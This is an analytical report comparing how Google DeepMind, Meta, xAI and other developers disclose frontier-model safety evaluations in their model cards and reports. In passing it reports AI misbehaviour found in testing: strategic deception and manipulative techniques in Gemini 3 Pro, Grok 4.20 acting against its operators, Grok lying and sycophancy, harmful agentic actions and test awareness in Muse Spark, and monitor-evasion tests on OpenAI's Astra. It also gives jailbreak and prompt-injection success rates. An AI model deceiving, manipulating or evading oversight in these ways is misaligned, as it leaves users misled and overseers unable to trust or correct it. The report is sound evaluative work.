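Some of these omissions change how a reader would understand the card. On weapons, the card makes it look as if Gemini 3 Pro wasn't capable enough to cause concern. In the framework report, Google DeepMind explains that the earlier Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the alert threshold, which is set below the critical level to warn the company that a model may be approaching it. Google at first couldn't rule out that Deep Think had also reached the critical level.

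Gemini 3 Pro didn't trigger the alert, although it did significantly better than Deep Think on LAB-Bench, a set of biology questions, and about as well on a virology test. Between the two models, Google had revised its framework to give more weight to expected real-world harm and less to capability alone. Gemini 3 Pro probably avoided the alert at least partly because of this revision. The new method may be better, and Google kept its safeguards in place, but a reader of the card would not learn that anything had changed.

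The cybersecurity score also needs the longer document. Google counts a challenge as solved if at least one attempt succeeds, and it gave Gemini 3 Pro 75 attempts at each. If a model succeeds with probability p on a single attempt, its chance of at least one success in N attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^N

A model that succeeds once in 50 attempts would therefore solve the challenge 78% of the time with 75 attempts, but only 18% of the time with ten. The two Gemini 2.0 models had between 10 and 30 attempts, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had 100. Gemini 3 Pro also had extra tools, including web search. Google acknowledges that these differences rule out a strict comparison between models, and says it cares more about finding the newest model's full ability. That is a sensible priority for a safety test, but readers of the card could mistake "11 of 12" for a measure of reliability.

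To test for manipulation, Google recruited 610 people in the UK. Some discussed a topic with a chatbot told to persuade them, and others read flashcards with common arguments. Google then measured whether their opinions changed and whether they would donate to a cause or sign a petition. The card reports that Gemini 3 Pro was no more persuasive than Gemini 2.5 Pro. But in simulated conversations, Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative techniques more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, even when its only instruction was to help someone reach a decision.

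The card's line on misalignment is similarly incomplete. Outside testers found "a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances". Google's specialists agreed that users might occasionally encounter such behaviour, but considered severe harm very unlikely because the model was poor at stealth and at working out its own situation. An appendix quotes the model's reasoning during tests and training. In one training run that seemed contradictory or impossible, the model wrote "My trust in reality is fading" and drew a figure flipping a table. Google looked for cases of the model deliberately underperforming and found none. Google also says it ignores the content of the model's reasoning when calculating nearly all training rewards, to avoid teaching the model to write reasoning that looks safe but hides what it is doing.

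Even the framework report omits some results. In it, Google mentions a randomised trial in which novices attempted laboratory work using either language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, or only the internet. Google calls the preliminary results a useful signal but does not report them.

The everyday safety tests are in the card, not the framework report. Google DeepMind reports the results as changes from Gemini 2.5 Pro, such as a 10.4 percentage point improvement in text safety and a 3.1 point decline in image safety. It says its reviewers checked the apparent losses by hand and found that nearly all were false alarms or minor. But the card doesn't give the underlying rates. If the text score is the share of replies that break a policy, it could have fallen from 12% to 1.6% or from 50% to 39.6%. Readers can't work out the rates by adding up changes from older cards either, because Google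 revises the tests and warns that results in different cards aren't directly comparable.

### Gemini 3.1 Pro

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (February 2026) relies on earlier documents, much as an OpenAI addendum does. Ten of its entries, including those on architecture, training data, known limitations and safety policies, refer readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card. For details of the severe-risk tests and safeguards, it links to the Gemini 3 Pro framework report. That report is three months older than the card, so it can describe the methods but has no results for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

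Despite these references, the card is nine pages long, one more than its predecessor, because its table of severe-risk results contains more than the earlier card did. In tests of AI research, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 1.27, on a scale where 1 matches a human expert's solution. Google also gives the previous model's average, 1.04, which it had left out of that model's own card. On one task, Gemini 3.1 Pro cut a program's running time from 300 seconds to 47, while the human solution cut it to 94. Google says Gemini 3.1 Pro's average is below its alert threshold but doesn't give the threshold in the card.

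For manipulation, the new card gives a maximum odds ratio of 3.6, the same as for Gemini 3 Pro. With p₁ for the share of people whose beliefs changed after talking to the model and p₀ for the share after reading the non-AI material, the ratio is

[p₁ / (1 − p₁)] / [p₀ / (1 − p₀)]

If 20% changed their minds after reading, for instance, an odds ratio of 3.6 would mean that about 47% did so after talking to the model. This is a large effect for a result reported as "not reached", and the Gemini 3 Pro card gave no figure for it.

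The 3.1 card is less informative about cybersecurity, however, than the one before. Google tested this area more heavily because Gemini 3 Pro had already reached the alert threshold, and found the new model more capable. But it gives no scores, so readers can't tell whether Gemini 3.1 Pro solved any of the 13 harder challenges that its predecessor failed. Google does say that the model's Deep Think mode, which uses more computing time on a problem, did considerably worse than the ordinary mode once cost was taken into account.

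The Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro cards give identical verdicts, so anyone who reads only the last column will miss that the newer model was closer to several thresholds. In November, Google described Gemini 3 Pro's information on weapons as "accurate and occasionally actionable". In February, it described Gemini 3.1 Pro's as "highly accurate and actionable", though still not new or complete enough at critical stages to reach the threshold. Gemini 3.1 Pro also passed, almost every time, three situational awareness tests that no earlier model had passed consistently.

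### The gap before Gemini 4

Under its framework, Google assesses the risks of a new frontier model before its first external release, and repeats the assessment for later versions if they have meaningful new abilities or perform materially better. It does not commit to publishing a separate report each time. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, had a full evaluation but no separate framework report.

The next releases were mostly smaller models in the Flash line. According to Google DeepMind's list of model cards, the card for Gemini 3.5 Flash dates from 19 May 2026, and cards for 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash followed by 2 September. In late July, ten weeks after the 3.5 Flash card, Google DeepMind's frontier safety page still offered only one safety report, on Gemini 3 Pro. Google says on that page that the safety reports contain the full results and the model cards summarise them, so readers had only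 a summary for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

Google does not seem to have published a comparable report on Gemini 3.5. Such a report would most naturally have come with 3.5 Pro, the larger model. That model missed its planned June launch, and Google was still testing it with partners in July, according to 9to5Google's *What Google has teased about Gemini 4* (2026). By late November, Google's list still had no card for it, which suggests that the company moved on to Gemini 4 without releasing 3.5 Pro widely.

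The Flash cards also depend on one another. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) describes the model as built on 3.5 Flash and part of the Gemini 3 series. The critic in Fortune had worried about this situation a year earlier, with one full report for a family and a growing number of variants. Sixteen other Gemini cards on the list are dated between the Gemini 3 Pro and Argon cards. Many are for specialised audio or image models, which may not need a long report, but several are for general-purpose models that people use for coding and office work.

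### Gemini 4 Argon

Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google announced Argon on 30 September 2026. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presented it as a model for coding, office work and cyber defence that would be available soon. The model card followed on 13 October, and the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* came out the same month.

| Document | Published | Pages |
|---|---|---:|
| Gemini 1.5 technical report | March 2024 | At least 78 |
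| Gemini 2.5 technical report | July 2025 | At least 43 |
| Gemini 3 Pro model card | November 2025 | 8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro framework report | November 2025 | 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro model card | February 2026 | 9 |
| Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report | October 2026 | At least 92 |

The Argon report is about as long as the early technical reports, but it covers only safety and security. Its contents list shows where Google added material. The next table gives the number of pages from each heading to the next in the two safety reports.

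| Subject | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---:|---:|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 3 | 12 |
| Cybersecurity | 2 | 7 |
| Harmful manipulation | 3 | 15 |
| AI research, misalignment and loss of control | 7 | At least 29 |
| Safeguards | 2 | 13 |

The comparison slightly exaggerates the growth. Google used a separate opening section of the Gemini 3 Pro report to explain how each kind of harm might come about. In the Argon report, it put that explanation under each subject, where it takes up about a page. Google also had more thresholds to report on, because it had added "tracked capability levels" in April 2026 with version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). According to Frontier Risk's commentary on the update, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, these levels trigger an assessment and safeguards when a risk becomes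 significant but before it becomes critical. The tracked levels take up about five pages of the Argon report.

This can't explain most of the growth. Safeguards are the clearest case. The Gemini 3 Pro report has one short paragraph on whether Google's safeguards work, which says that red teams test them continually but gives no results. The Argon report has eight pages on this question, covering which misuse the safeguards catch, how well they resist jailbreaks and how Google rates a jailbreak's severity. Five more pages describe the safeguards themselves, including monitoring after launch and a programme called Fairwind that gives approved users special access.

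Google has also changed how it assesses loss of control. For Gemini 3 Pro, it treated misalignment as an exploratory subject and relied on 15 tests of stealth and situational awareness. For Argon, it added an overall assessment of about eleven pages, three of them on the assumptions behind its conclusion. An alignment assessment follows, covering cheating and the model going beyond its instructions. Google also found that Argon does not significantly speed up AI research from start to finish, though AI is automating some parts of the work while humans stay involved. The Gemini 3 Pro report contained benchmark scores on AI research but no such account of research inside the company.

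### How Google compares with its peers

Critics of Google's disclosures have a strong case for the period before Argon. Google's two documents on Gemini 3 Pro total 33 pages, while Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.5, from the same month, has about 150. The gap grew in February 2026, when Google published nine pages on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic published 212 on Claude Opus 4.6. Google also withheld the names of its outside testers, which Mowshowitz said he could not understand.

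Expert reviewers saw a smaller gap than document length suggests. In its July 2026 review, which predates the Argon report, the Future of Life Institute gave Google the same grade for risk assessment as Anthropic and OpenAI. Among companies with that grade, it ranked OpenAI first for its broader set of tests and more varied outside testing.

Google also publishes much of its safety work in research papers. In the Gemini 3 Pro framework report, Google DeepMind cites one paper for the design of its cybersecurity tests, another for its tests of stealth and situational awareness, and others for manipulation and for the readability of a model's reasoning. Anthropic and OpenAI explain many of their methods inside their cards, so a comparison that ignored these papers would be unfair to Google. The papers should count toward Google's disclosure because Google cites them where it uses each method.

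However, the papers can fill in only the methods that the cards leave out. They don't contain the cybersecurity scores missing from the Gemini 3.1 Pro card or the underlying rates for the everyday safety tests. They also don't always cover newer tests. Google based its verdict that Gemini 3 Pro was below the critical level for cybersecurity partly on the 13 newer challenges, but wrote only that it hoped to report more details of them in the future.

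Google discloses more than Anthropic on some subjects. In the Gemini 3 Pro card, it says the model is a "mixture of experts", in which only part of the network processes each piece of text. It also names the type of chip and the software it used for training, and lists user data from its own products among the sources of training data. Like Anthropic, it doesn't disclose the model's size or how much computing power it used for training.

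The Gemini 3 Pro documents give a reasonable account of severe risks but cover alignment and everyday behaviour much more thinly than Anthropic did at the time. Google has come much closer with Argon, whose report is at least 92 pages, similar in length to OpenAI's card for Astra. The remaining weakness is how much Google's disclosure varies between releases. A business that adopted Gemini 3.6 Flash in July 2026 could read its model card, but the most recent full report on Google's frontier safety page was eight months old and covered a different model.

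## What do Meta, xAI and other developers publish?

Meta and xAI both published much longer documents in 2026 than in 2025. Meta's April 2026 report on Muse Spark has at least 156 pages, about as many as Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.5, and nearly all of them cover safety and behaviour. xAI's Grok cards grew from six pages to about 40 in nine months, but most of the added pages cover coding, office work and engineering.

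### Meta's Muse Spark report

Meta's card for its previous models, Llama 4, was closer to the 2019 proposal. It gave the models' size, training hardware and estimated carbon emissions, and described the tests for weapons and cyberattacks in a few paragraphs without scores. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* emphasizes the safety tests over the model's details. It has no section on the model's size or training, and Meta describes its data collection in a separate document, *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026). Muse Spark launched on 8 April (Fortune, 2026), but the report is dated 28 April, so people were using the model for almost three weeks before the full results came out.

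The table gives the number of pages from each heading to the next in this report and in its successor, Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026).

| Subject | Muse Spark, April 2026 | Muse Spark 1.1, July 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Introduction and summary | 11 | 6 |
| Chemical and biological risks | 19 | 7 |
| Cybersecurity | 15 | 20 |
| Loss of control | 22 | 8 |
| Resistance to jailbreaks and prompt injection | 23 | 11 |
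| Model behaviour | 44 | 43 |
| Content safety | 10 | No section |
| Capability benchmarks | No section | 11 |

Model behaviour takes up the most space in both reports, including honesty, flattery, privacy and scheming, as well as open-ended work on the model's personality and values. The open-ended part grew from 17 pages to 27 in the second report, for which Meta also interviewed the model about its moral status and asked for its views on its own training. Anthropic asks Claude similar questions in its welfare assessments.

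Meta compares Muse Spark with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on most tests, which helps because a score on an unfamiliar test means little by itself. In one test of whether models take harmful actions when working as agents, Muse Spark did so 47.7% of the time and Gemini 51.4%, while GPT-5.4 and Claude never did. On AgentDojo, a prompt injection test, attacks succeeded against Muse Spark in 11.7% of attempts and against each of the other three in 3% or less. Meta put these results in a summary table near the front, next to tests where its model came first.

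The comparisons have gaps, most of which Meta discloses in footnotes. Claude refused so many biology and chemistry questions that Meta left it out of those capability tests. Meta took some of the other companies' scores from those companies' cards, where the test set-up doesn't always match Meta's. Claude's score on CyBench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, covers only 37 of them. On a machine-learning test, Claude and Gemini seemed to reproduce winning solutions from their training data, which would inflate their scores.

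Muse Spark also often detected that it was being tested. It mentioned that it might be in a test in 19.8% of samples from public benchmarks, compared with 2.0% from Meta's internal ones. Meta found signs that this had changed the model's behaviour in three of 20 evaluations, none of which concerned dangerous capabilities or influenced the launch. Test awareness still weakens the evidence from the behaviour tests, because a model may behave better when it detects a test than it would in use.

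Meta's safety framework, the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, requires the risk that remains after safeguards to be "moderate or lower" before release. Meta concluded that all three severe risks met this requirement. Chemical and biological risk was "high" before safeguards, so Meta's conclusion about it depends on how well the safeguards work. Meta describes how often the product refuses dangerous requests but withholds its full list of safeguards because it says disclosure would weaken them. Its conclusions apply only to the Meta AI assistant, since outside developers could not yet build on the model.

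According to the report, Meta's Chief AI Officer and its Director of Alignment and Risk decided on the risk levels. The report gives much less information about ordinary harmful content. Meta says it set internal limits for the assistant, partly by looking at competing products, and that the assistant met them, but it doesn't publish the limits or the results.

### Later Muse models

Meta's next report covered Muse Spark Contemplating, which has several agents work on a problem and reasons for longer. Meta ran only some of the original tests, chosen for their relevance to the stronger reasoning, and relied on its existing safeguards. Readers need the first report to understand the second, as with many of OpenAI's addenda.

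The Muse Spark 1.1 report is more substantial because Meta was opening the model to outside developers, who could give it tools and their own instructions. Meta therefore focused its assessment on developer access, which allows the widest range of uses. On the agent test, the new model took harmful actions in 1.1% of runs, down from 47.7% for its predecessor. Successful prompt injections on AgentDojo fell from 11.9% to 0.7%.

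Some of the original Muse Spark's scores differ between the April and July reports. On a jailbreak test labelled StrongREJECT v2 in both, attacks on the model succeeded 44.6% of the time in the April report and 25.2% in the July one. Gemini 3.1 Pro's figure fell from 81.7% to 51.0%. Because both models' scores fell so much, the test or its settings had probably changed. Comparing the two versions of Muse Spark within the July report is therefore a more reliable way to measure improvement than comparing scores across reports.

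Free Systems lists Muse Spark 1.2 for August 2026 and 1.3 for September, and Muse Wonder followed in October. In April, Meta promised additional reports if a version might present distinct risks or if it released the model in a substantially different setting, which leaves Meta to decide when a new model needs a report. The findings from April and July can't be assumed to apply to the later models, because Meta rated cyber risk before safeguards "moderate or lower" in April but could not rule out "high" in July.

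### xAI's Grok cards

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card, as Nolan reported in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports* (2025). A card followed in August. Later cards came out closer to release and became longer.

| Card | Date | Pages |
|---|---|---:|
| Grok 4.1 | 17 November 2025 | 6 |
| Grok 4.20 | 7 April 2026 | 8 |
| Grok 4.5 | 14 July 2026 | At least 27 |
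| Grok 4.6 | 12 August 2026 | At least 40 |

xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) sorts its tests into three groups. "Abuse potential" covers whether the model refuses harmful requests, "concerning propensities" covers lying and flattery, and "dual-use capabilities" covers weapons, hacking and persuasion. xAI doesn't assign the model a risk level in any of them.

The card is short but includes some useful numbers. A filter meant to block dangerous biology questions missed 3% of them, and 20% when the tester added a prompt injection. xAI also admitted that it had mistakenly tested refusals only in English for earlier cards.

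xAI is less candid about lying and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) in the text of the card than in its tables. It writes that training reduced both, but the tables show that the reasoning version of Grok 4.1 lied in 49% of cases on a test of honesty under pressure, compared with 43% for Grok 4, and that its sycophancy rate was 19%, up from Grok 4's 7%. The training may have helped compared with no such training, but xAI gives no figures for a version without it and doesn't mention that the new model did worse than the old one.

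xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) added a section on loss of control. An automated audit put the model in situations designed to bring out bad behaviour, including sabotage. Grok 4.20 occasionally acted against the people operating it when it found evidence of extreme harm, such as a plan to flood a village, though less often than earlier models.

Text reused from an older card again hid a decline. Both the 4.1 and 4.20 cards say that Grok "refuses most requests" on AgentHarm, a test of malicious tasks for agents. But the share of requests it carried out rose from 14% for the reasoning version of Grok 4.1 to 30% for Grok 4.20, and the success rate of prompt injections rose from 5% to 33%. The 4.20 card gives only the new model's results on these tests, so readers need the older card to see the change. The 4.20 card also repeats the claim that Grok does worse than humans on a gene-cloning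 test. That was true of Grok 4.1, but Grok 4.20 scored 67% and the humans 60%.

xAI, which now does business as SpaceXAI, published its *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) a month before the Grok 4.6 card and with nearly the same layout, though Campsie and colleagues call Grok 4.6 the first Grok model with extensive documentation. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the launch of Grok 4.5 on 8 July, six days before the date on its card.

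SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) says its main purpose is to describe what the model can do, and it spends 21 pages on capabilities and about 11 on safety. Outside companies ran many of the capability tests on Grok 4.6 and its rivals, which makes the scores more credible than if the company had run every test itself. The card also describes Grok 4.6 as part of a "1.5T-scale" family, which presumably means about 1.5 trillion parameters. Anthropic and Google withhold the size of their models.

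The Grok 4.5 card already had sections on child safety and self-harm, which the April card lacked. The Grok 4.6 card added two cybersecurity tests and two biology tests. It also reports that Grok 4.6 did worse than Grok 4.5 on some tests. In one jailbreak test, it complied with 3.9% of the attacks, up from 1.5% for Grok 4.5, although it did much better on another. Most of the card's tables compare the model only with Grok 4.5, so readers can't tell how it compares with other companies' models in areas such as self-harm.

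xAI also left out tests that it had reported in April. The Grok 4.6 card has no automated alignment audit, no results from AgentHarm or AgentDojo, and no test of manipulation. These omissions matter because xAI sells Grok 4.6 mainly for work as an agent, and AgentHarm and AgentDojo are the tests on which Grok 4.20 had done badly. The honesty test changed too. Grok 4.20 had a dishonesty rate of 27%, while the rate for Grok 4.5 was 0.67%. In between, xAI had stopped counting obvious role-play as lying, so the model may have improved much less than those figures suggest.

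xAI's new cards have a section on the models' ability to do AI research, placed in the capability pages. The Future of Life Institute had criticised xAI for publishing no data on this. In one trial, an early version of Grok 4.6 spent five hours looking for ways to make itself run faster. It tried 297 changes and proposed seven, three of which xAI put into use. OpenAI and Google treat such abilities as a possible severe risk and compare them with a threshold, while xAI presents them as progress towards better models and gives no threshold in that section.

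At least one result in these cards is probably a copying error. On DeepSearchQA, a web research test, the July card gives 40.7% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 38.4% for Grok 4.5, the same scores it gives the two models on an unrelated database test one page earlier. The August card gives 84.8% and 85.3%, which puts Grok ahead. xAI corrected four other sets of results in the August card five days after the card's original date and listed them in a change log.

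xAI has already released a newer model. Google Cloud's *xAI Grok models* lists Grok 4.7, which the August card doesn't cover.

### The same risk in six pages and in 156

Some of the extra length in Meta's report is on cybersecurity. The Muse Spark report has about 15 pages on the subject, while xAI's Grok 4.1 card has two scores and one sentence of results on hacking ability.

| Question | Grok 4.1 card | Muse Spark report |
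|---|---|---|
| Does the model know about hacking? | 84% on a multiple-choice test | 89.8% on the same test, with scores for three rivals |
| Can it solve hacking puzzles? | 39% on CyBench | 65.4% on CyBench, 72.0% on 198 other puzzles, with results by type and difficulty |
| Can it exploit flaws in real software? | Not reported | 43.5% on CyberGym |
| Can it attack a whole network? | Not reported | 0 of 10 scenarios |
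| Can it deceive people for a scam? | No scam test | 57.3 on simulated conversations, with scores for three open models |
| Does it write insecure code? | Not reported | About as often as rivals |
| How serious is the risk? | Similar to other leading models, well below human experts | "Moderate or lower", judged against three kinds of attack |

The two models came out five months apart, so their scores aren't a fair comparison of the companies. The difference in how the companies explain their scores is more informative. xAI compares Grok 4.1 with other leading models and with human experts on CyBench, but its table gives no score for either, so readers have to take both comparisons on trust.

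Meta explains how it ran CyBench, a set of cybersecurity puzzles. The model could use a command line and run Python, and it had up to 24 hours for each attempt. It could submit 100 answers per puzzle, and allowing only one would have lowered its score by 5.6 percentage points. Meta checked every success for cheating and rejected a few in which the model had found a published solution. The success rate rose from 65.4% with one attempt at each puzzle to 82.2% with 30. An attacker can try many times, so the higher figure may be closer to the real danger.

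The most important evidence for Meta's verdict comes from tests that xAI didn't report for Grok 4.1. Muse Spark completed 70% of isolated attack steps but none of the ten scenarios that required combining such steps to move through a network. Meta concluded that the model could not yet carry out the attacks its framework covers. A CyBench score alone could not support that conclusion, because each CyBench puzzle usually tests a single weakness. The security company Irregular wrote the network scenarios and keeps them private, so outsiders can follow Meta's reasoning but can't repeat the test.

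xAI's reasoning was still thin in April 2026. Grok 4.20 solved 53% of CyBench, and xAI concluded that it did not substantially increase risk because it was no better than the best existing models. That argument works only if attackers can already use those models just as easily, and if their safeguards are no stronger than Grok's. The card establishes neither.

By the summer, xAI and Meta were both reporting more. Grok 4.6's card describes four cybersecurity tests over three pages. One measures whether the safeguards block harmful requests without blocking harmless ones, and in it the model complied with 6.9% of the harmful or dual-use requests and refused none of the harmless ones. The July report on Muse Spark 1.1 gives a CyBench score of 92.9%, up from 65.4%, though the model still succeeded in only 0.5% of attempts at the network scenarios.

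Meta and xAI drew different conclusions from their summer cybersecurity results. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 scored 59.0% on CyberGym, and Meta could not rule out "high" cyber risk before safeguards. xAI's Grok 4.6 scored 79.7% without safeguards on a test of the same name. The set-ups differ, so the comparison is rough, but the gap of about 20 points suggests that Grok is at least as capable on this kind of task. Yet xAI gives no risk level in its cybersecurity section. It says the model's abilities are most useful to defenders, although two of the four tests measure how well the model can exploit flaws.

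xAI reported a CyberGym score of 80.4% for Grok 4.5 in its July card and 79.0% in its August card. Grok 4.6 scored between the two, so it did slightly worse than its predecessor by the July figure and slightly better by the August one. xAI doesn't mention the difference in the change log.

### Amazon, Microsoft and Mistral

According to Meta, Amazon tests its Nova models on the cybersecurity benchmark CyBench before release, as do other developers, including Anthropic and xAI. Sharing a benchmark makes some comparison possible, but CyBench covers only part of cybersecurity risk. The Future of Life Institute's index doesn't grade Amazon, so it includes no expert judgment of the company's other safety tests.

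Microsoft isn't in that index either. It scored about 80% in the AI Transparency Atlas, but this is weak evidence of detailed safety reporting, since xAI scored about the same when its latest card was six pages long.

Mistral, a French company, scored lowest overall among the nine developers the institute grades, with 0.33 out of a possible 4.3. It got an F for its safety framework, and the institute urged it to publish a full one. Without one, readers don't have a complete set of thresholds for judging any dangerous-capability results Mistral reports. The institute also found that Mistral's models did poorly on outside safety benchmarks. Free Systems lists two recent Mistral models, Medium 3.5 from May 2026 and Le Chaton Fat from June. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so its grade may not reflect anything Mistral published about Le Chaton Fat.

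## Which tests do most cards report, and which do they leave out?

The five American companies in the Future of Life Institute's index (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) all report tests of biological, chemical and cyber risk. Their reporting varies more on manipulation and automated AI research. None of the flagship cards the institute examined in June 2026 included a new human uplift trial. The other four companies, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral, reported almost nothing on these subjects.

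The institute looked at one flagship model per company: OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Meta's Muse Spark, xAI's Grok 4.1, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max, Z.ai's GLM-5, DeepSeek V4 and Mistral Large 3. It used evidence up to 3 June. In the table, the rows on risks use newer cards for the five American companies, while the last three rows describe the models listed here.

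| Subject | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI | DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest document used | Mythos 5.2, November | GPT-6 Astra, September | Gemini 4 Argon, October | Muse Spark 1.1, July | Grok 4.6, August | June models only |
| Biology and chemistry | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cybersecurity | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Z.ai only, as an ordinary benchmark |
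| Automated AI research | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, in the April report | Since July, as an ability and not a risk | No |
| Misalignment | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly; no alignment audit since April | No |
| Manipulation | Yes | No | Yes | Only scams, under cybersecurity | In April, but not in August | No |
| Elicitation methods | Extra computing time, tools, fewer refusals | Extra computing time, tools, fewer refusals | Extra computing time, tools, repeated questioning | Extra computing time, tools, fewer refusals | Fewer refusals | No |
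| New human uplift trial | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Tested version is the released one | Yes | Yes | No, but Google described the changes | Yes | Not stated | Z.ai yes; others not stated |

The last column may be out of date. Free Systems lists an August card for DeepSeek V4-Pro and a May card for Mistral Medium 3.5, which is newer than the Mistral model the institute examined. The institute also used xAI's November 2025 card for Grok 4.1, although xAI had published one for Grok 4.20 in April.

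Regulation may explain some of the blanks for the three Chinese companies. According to the institute, China has no binding national rule that explicitly covers severe risks from frontier models. A draft standard from Shanghai names weapons, deception and self-replication as dangers, but the evaluation it would require is narrower, covering cyberattacks. The same explanation doesn't apply to Mistral, which is based in the EU, where a code of practice asks signatories to run state-of-the-art tests for severe risks.

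### Biology, chemistry and cybersecurity

Developers can use some of the same biology tests, which makes this row easier to fill than most. Anthropic, Google and xAI used a virology test from the biosecurity group SecureBio, and OpenAI used 350 unpublished virology questions from the same group. But xAI left out the questions with images, so its score isn't comparable with scores from the full test.

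OpenAI's entry for GPT-5.5 lists seven of its own biology and chemistry tests. For one of them, experts wrote 52 laboratory protocols, and OpenAI asked three questions about what could go wrong with each. OpenAI also gave the test to 12 people with PhDs, whose 80th percentile score was 36.4%, so readers can compare a model's score with theirs. xAI's entry for Grok 4.1 covers five kinds of question, from general knowledge to gene cloning, but the institute describes the results only as broadly similar to those of Grok 4 and other models.

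The row's label also makes chemistry look better covered than it is. Anthropic had nine biology experts and two chemistry experts probe Opus 4.7. Its card for Fable 5.1 lists the tests with human participants under "biological and chemical" risk, but it lists the automated tests, which fill far more pages, under "biological" risk alone. Of the five American entries from June, only Google's also covers radiological and nuclear weapons.

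In cybersecurity, whether a company gets a "yes" can depend on what it says a score is for. Z.ai reported that GLM-5 scored 43.2% on CyberGym, a test of finding flaws in real open-source software, and presented the score as a measure of the model's skill. Muse Spark scored 43.5% on a test of the same name, and Meta used that result in assessing whether the model could cause severe harm. The set-ups may differ, but if the two scores are roughly comparable, Z.ai had much the same evidence of possible danger and drew no conclusion about risk from it.

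A developer can also report hacking tests in every card but change which tests it reports. Opus 4.7 solved 96% of the CyBench hacking puzzles it was given on a single attempt, and Anthropic acknowledged that frontier models were close to the maximum score on tests of this kind. Five months later, the Fable 5.1 card had no section headed CyBench or CyberGym. Anthropic had kept its test of attacks on the Firefox browser and added three other tests.

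### AI research, misalignment and manipulation

Grok 4.1 was the only one of the five American flagships in the June evidence with no results on automated AI research. xAI has since added a section on it. The companies that did report results measured rather different things:

- OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 41 real bugs from its own research experiments, and 20 problems that had each held up senior staff for at least a day.
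- Google used RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning tasks that each take a human several hours. It left out two of them because they need internet access.
- Anthropic ran several task-based tests on Opus 4.7 but didn't base its verdict on them. It looked for a sustained doubling in the pace of progress, and relied on a judgement about whether the model could replace senior researchers.

Anthropic's approach most directly addresses the question people care about, which is whether AI is speeding up AI development. It is also the hardest for outsiders to check, because the evidence is inside the company. METR examined the same question for Opus 5.5, using five tasks and ten business days of access.

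Every American company reports some evidence on misalignment, but for Grok 4.1, xAI reported only tests of lying under pressure and sycophancy. Those tests measure how a model treats the person it is talking to, not whether it would sabotage a project or evade a monitor, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all examine in some form. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 was "slightly more misaligned" than its predecessors in internal tests, with no evidence of high-severity misalignment.

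OpenAI's later tests of Astra were more adversarial. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), most of the troubling findings came from tests in which OpenAI pushed the model to evade monitoring. The company found no evidence that Astra hides its reasoning inside text about something else, but concluded that auditors need methods that don't rely only on reading a model's reasoning.

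A "yes" for misalignment also means less than a "yes" for biology, because the companies have committed to fewer actions in response to a bad result. Google calls misalignment an exploratory area and has no explicit criteria for how much of this risk it would accept. OpenAI's framework lists deliberate underperformance under "research categories", which are separate from the three categories it tracks with thresholds. A bad result therefore wouldn't automatically trigger action at either company.

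The institute praises Alibaba for disclosing more about its models' misalignment than its peers do, but the institute's evidence table has nothing on the subject for Qwen 3.5 Max. The disclosure may be in a document about another model, or in a different part of the institute's evidence.

The manipulation row is the most uneven, partly because the companies define manipulation differently. Anthropic tests whether a model can run a covert influence campaign. For Opus 4.7, it ran two scenarios, discouraging people from voting and dividing a country's public, each at three levels of simulated resistance from the social media platform. Google measures whether a chatbot changes real people's beliefs. Meta tests scam conversations but counts them as a cyber risk, so the institute marked manipulation as "Not Mentioned" for Muse Spark. The institute counted Grok 4.1's tests of lying and sycophancy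 as tests of both manipulation and misalignment.

So two filled cells may not be comparable, because a model could be persuasive in conversation but bad at managing 50 fake accounts, or the reverse. Anthropic's results can at least be compared with each other. In the Opus 5.5 card, it reports that a version of the model with reduced safety training ran the simulated campaigns better than Opus 5 and slightly worse than Mythos 5.1.

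### How hard the testers tried

The institute also examined what companies disclose about elicitation, the methods they use to draw out a model's full abilities. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all described giving their models tools and extra computing time. OpenAI, for instance, counted a hacking challenge as solved if the model managed it within 12 attempts. The only method xAI reported for Grok 4.1 was removing the safeguards. That deals with refusals, but the model may still do much less than it could with a command line and a few more hours.

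These details are useful partly because they can weaken a company's own case. Anthropic ran its cyber tests on Opus 4.7 at the default effort setting and without extended reasoning, though the model had a tool for writing down its thoughts between steps. A determined attacker would presumably use a higher effort setting. Meta ran its most sensitive biology tests on an isolated computer cluster with no outside tools, and it calls the results a lower bound. Readers can allow for these limits, but with Grok 4.1 they have to guess how much better the model could have done.

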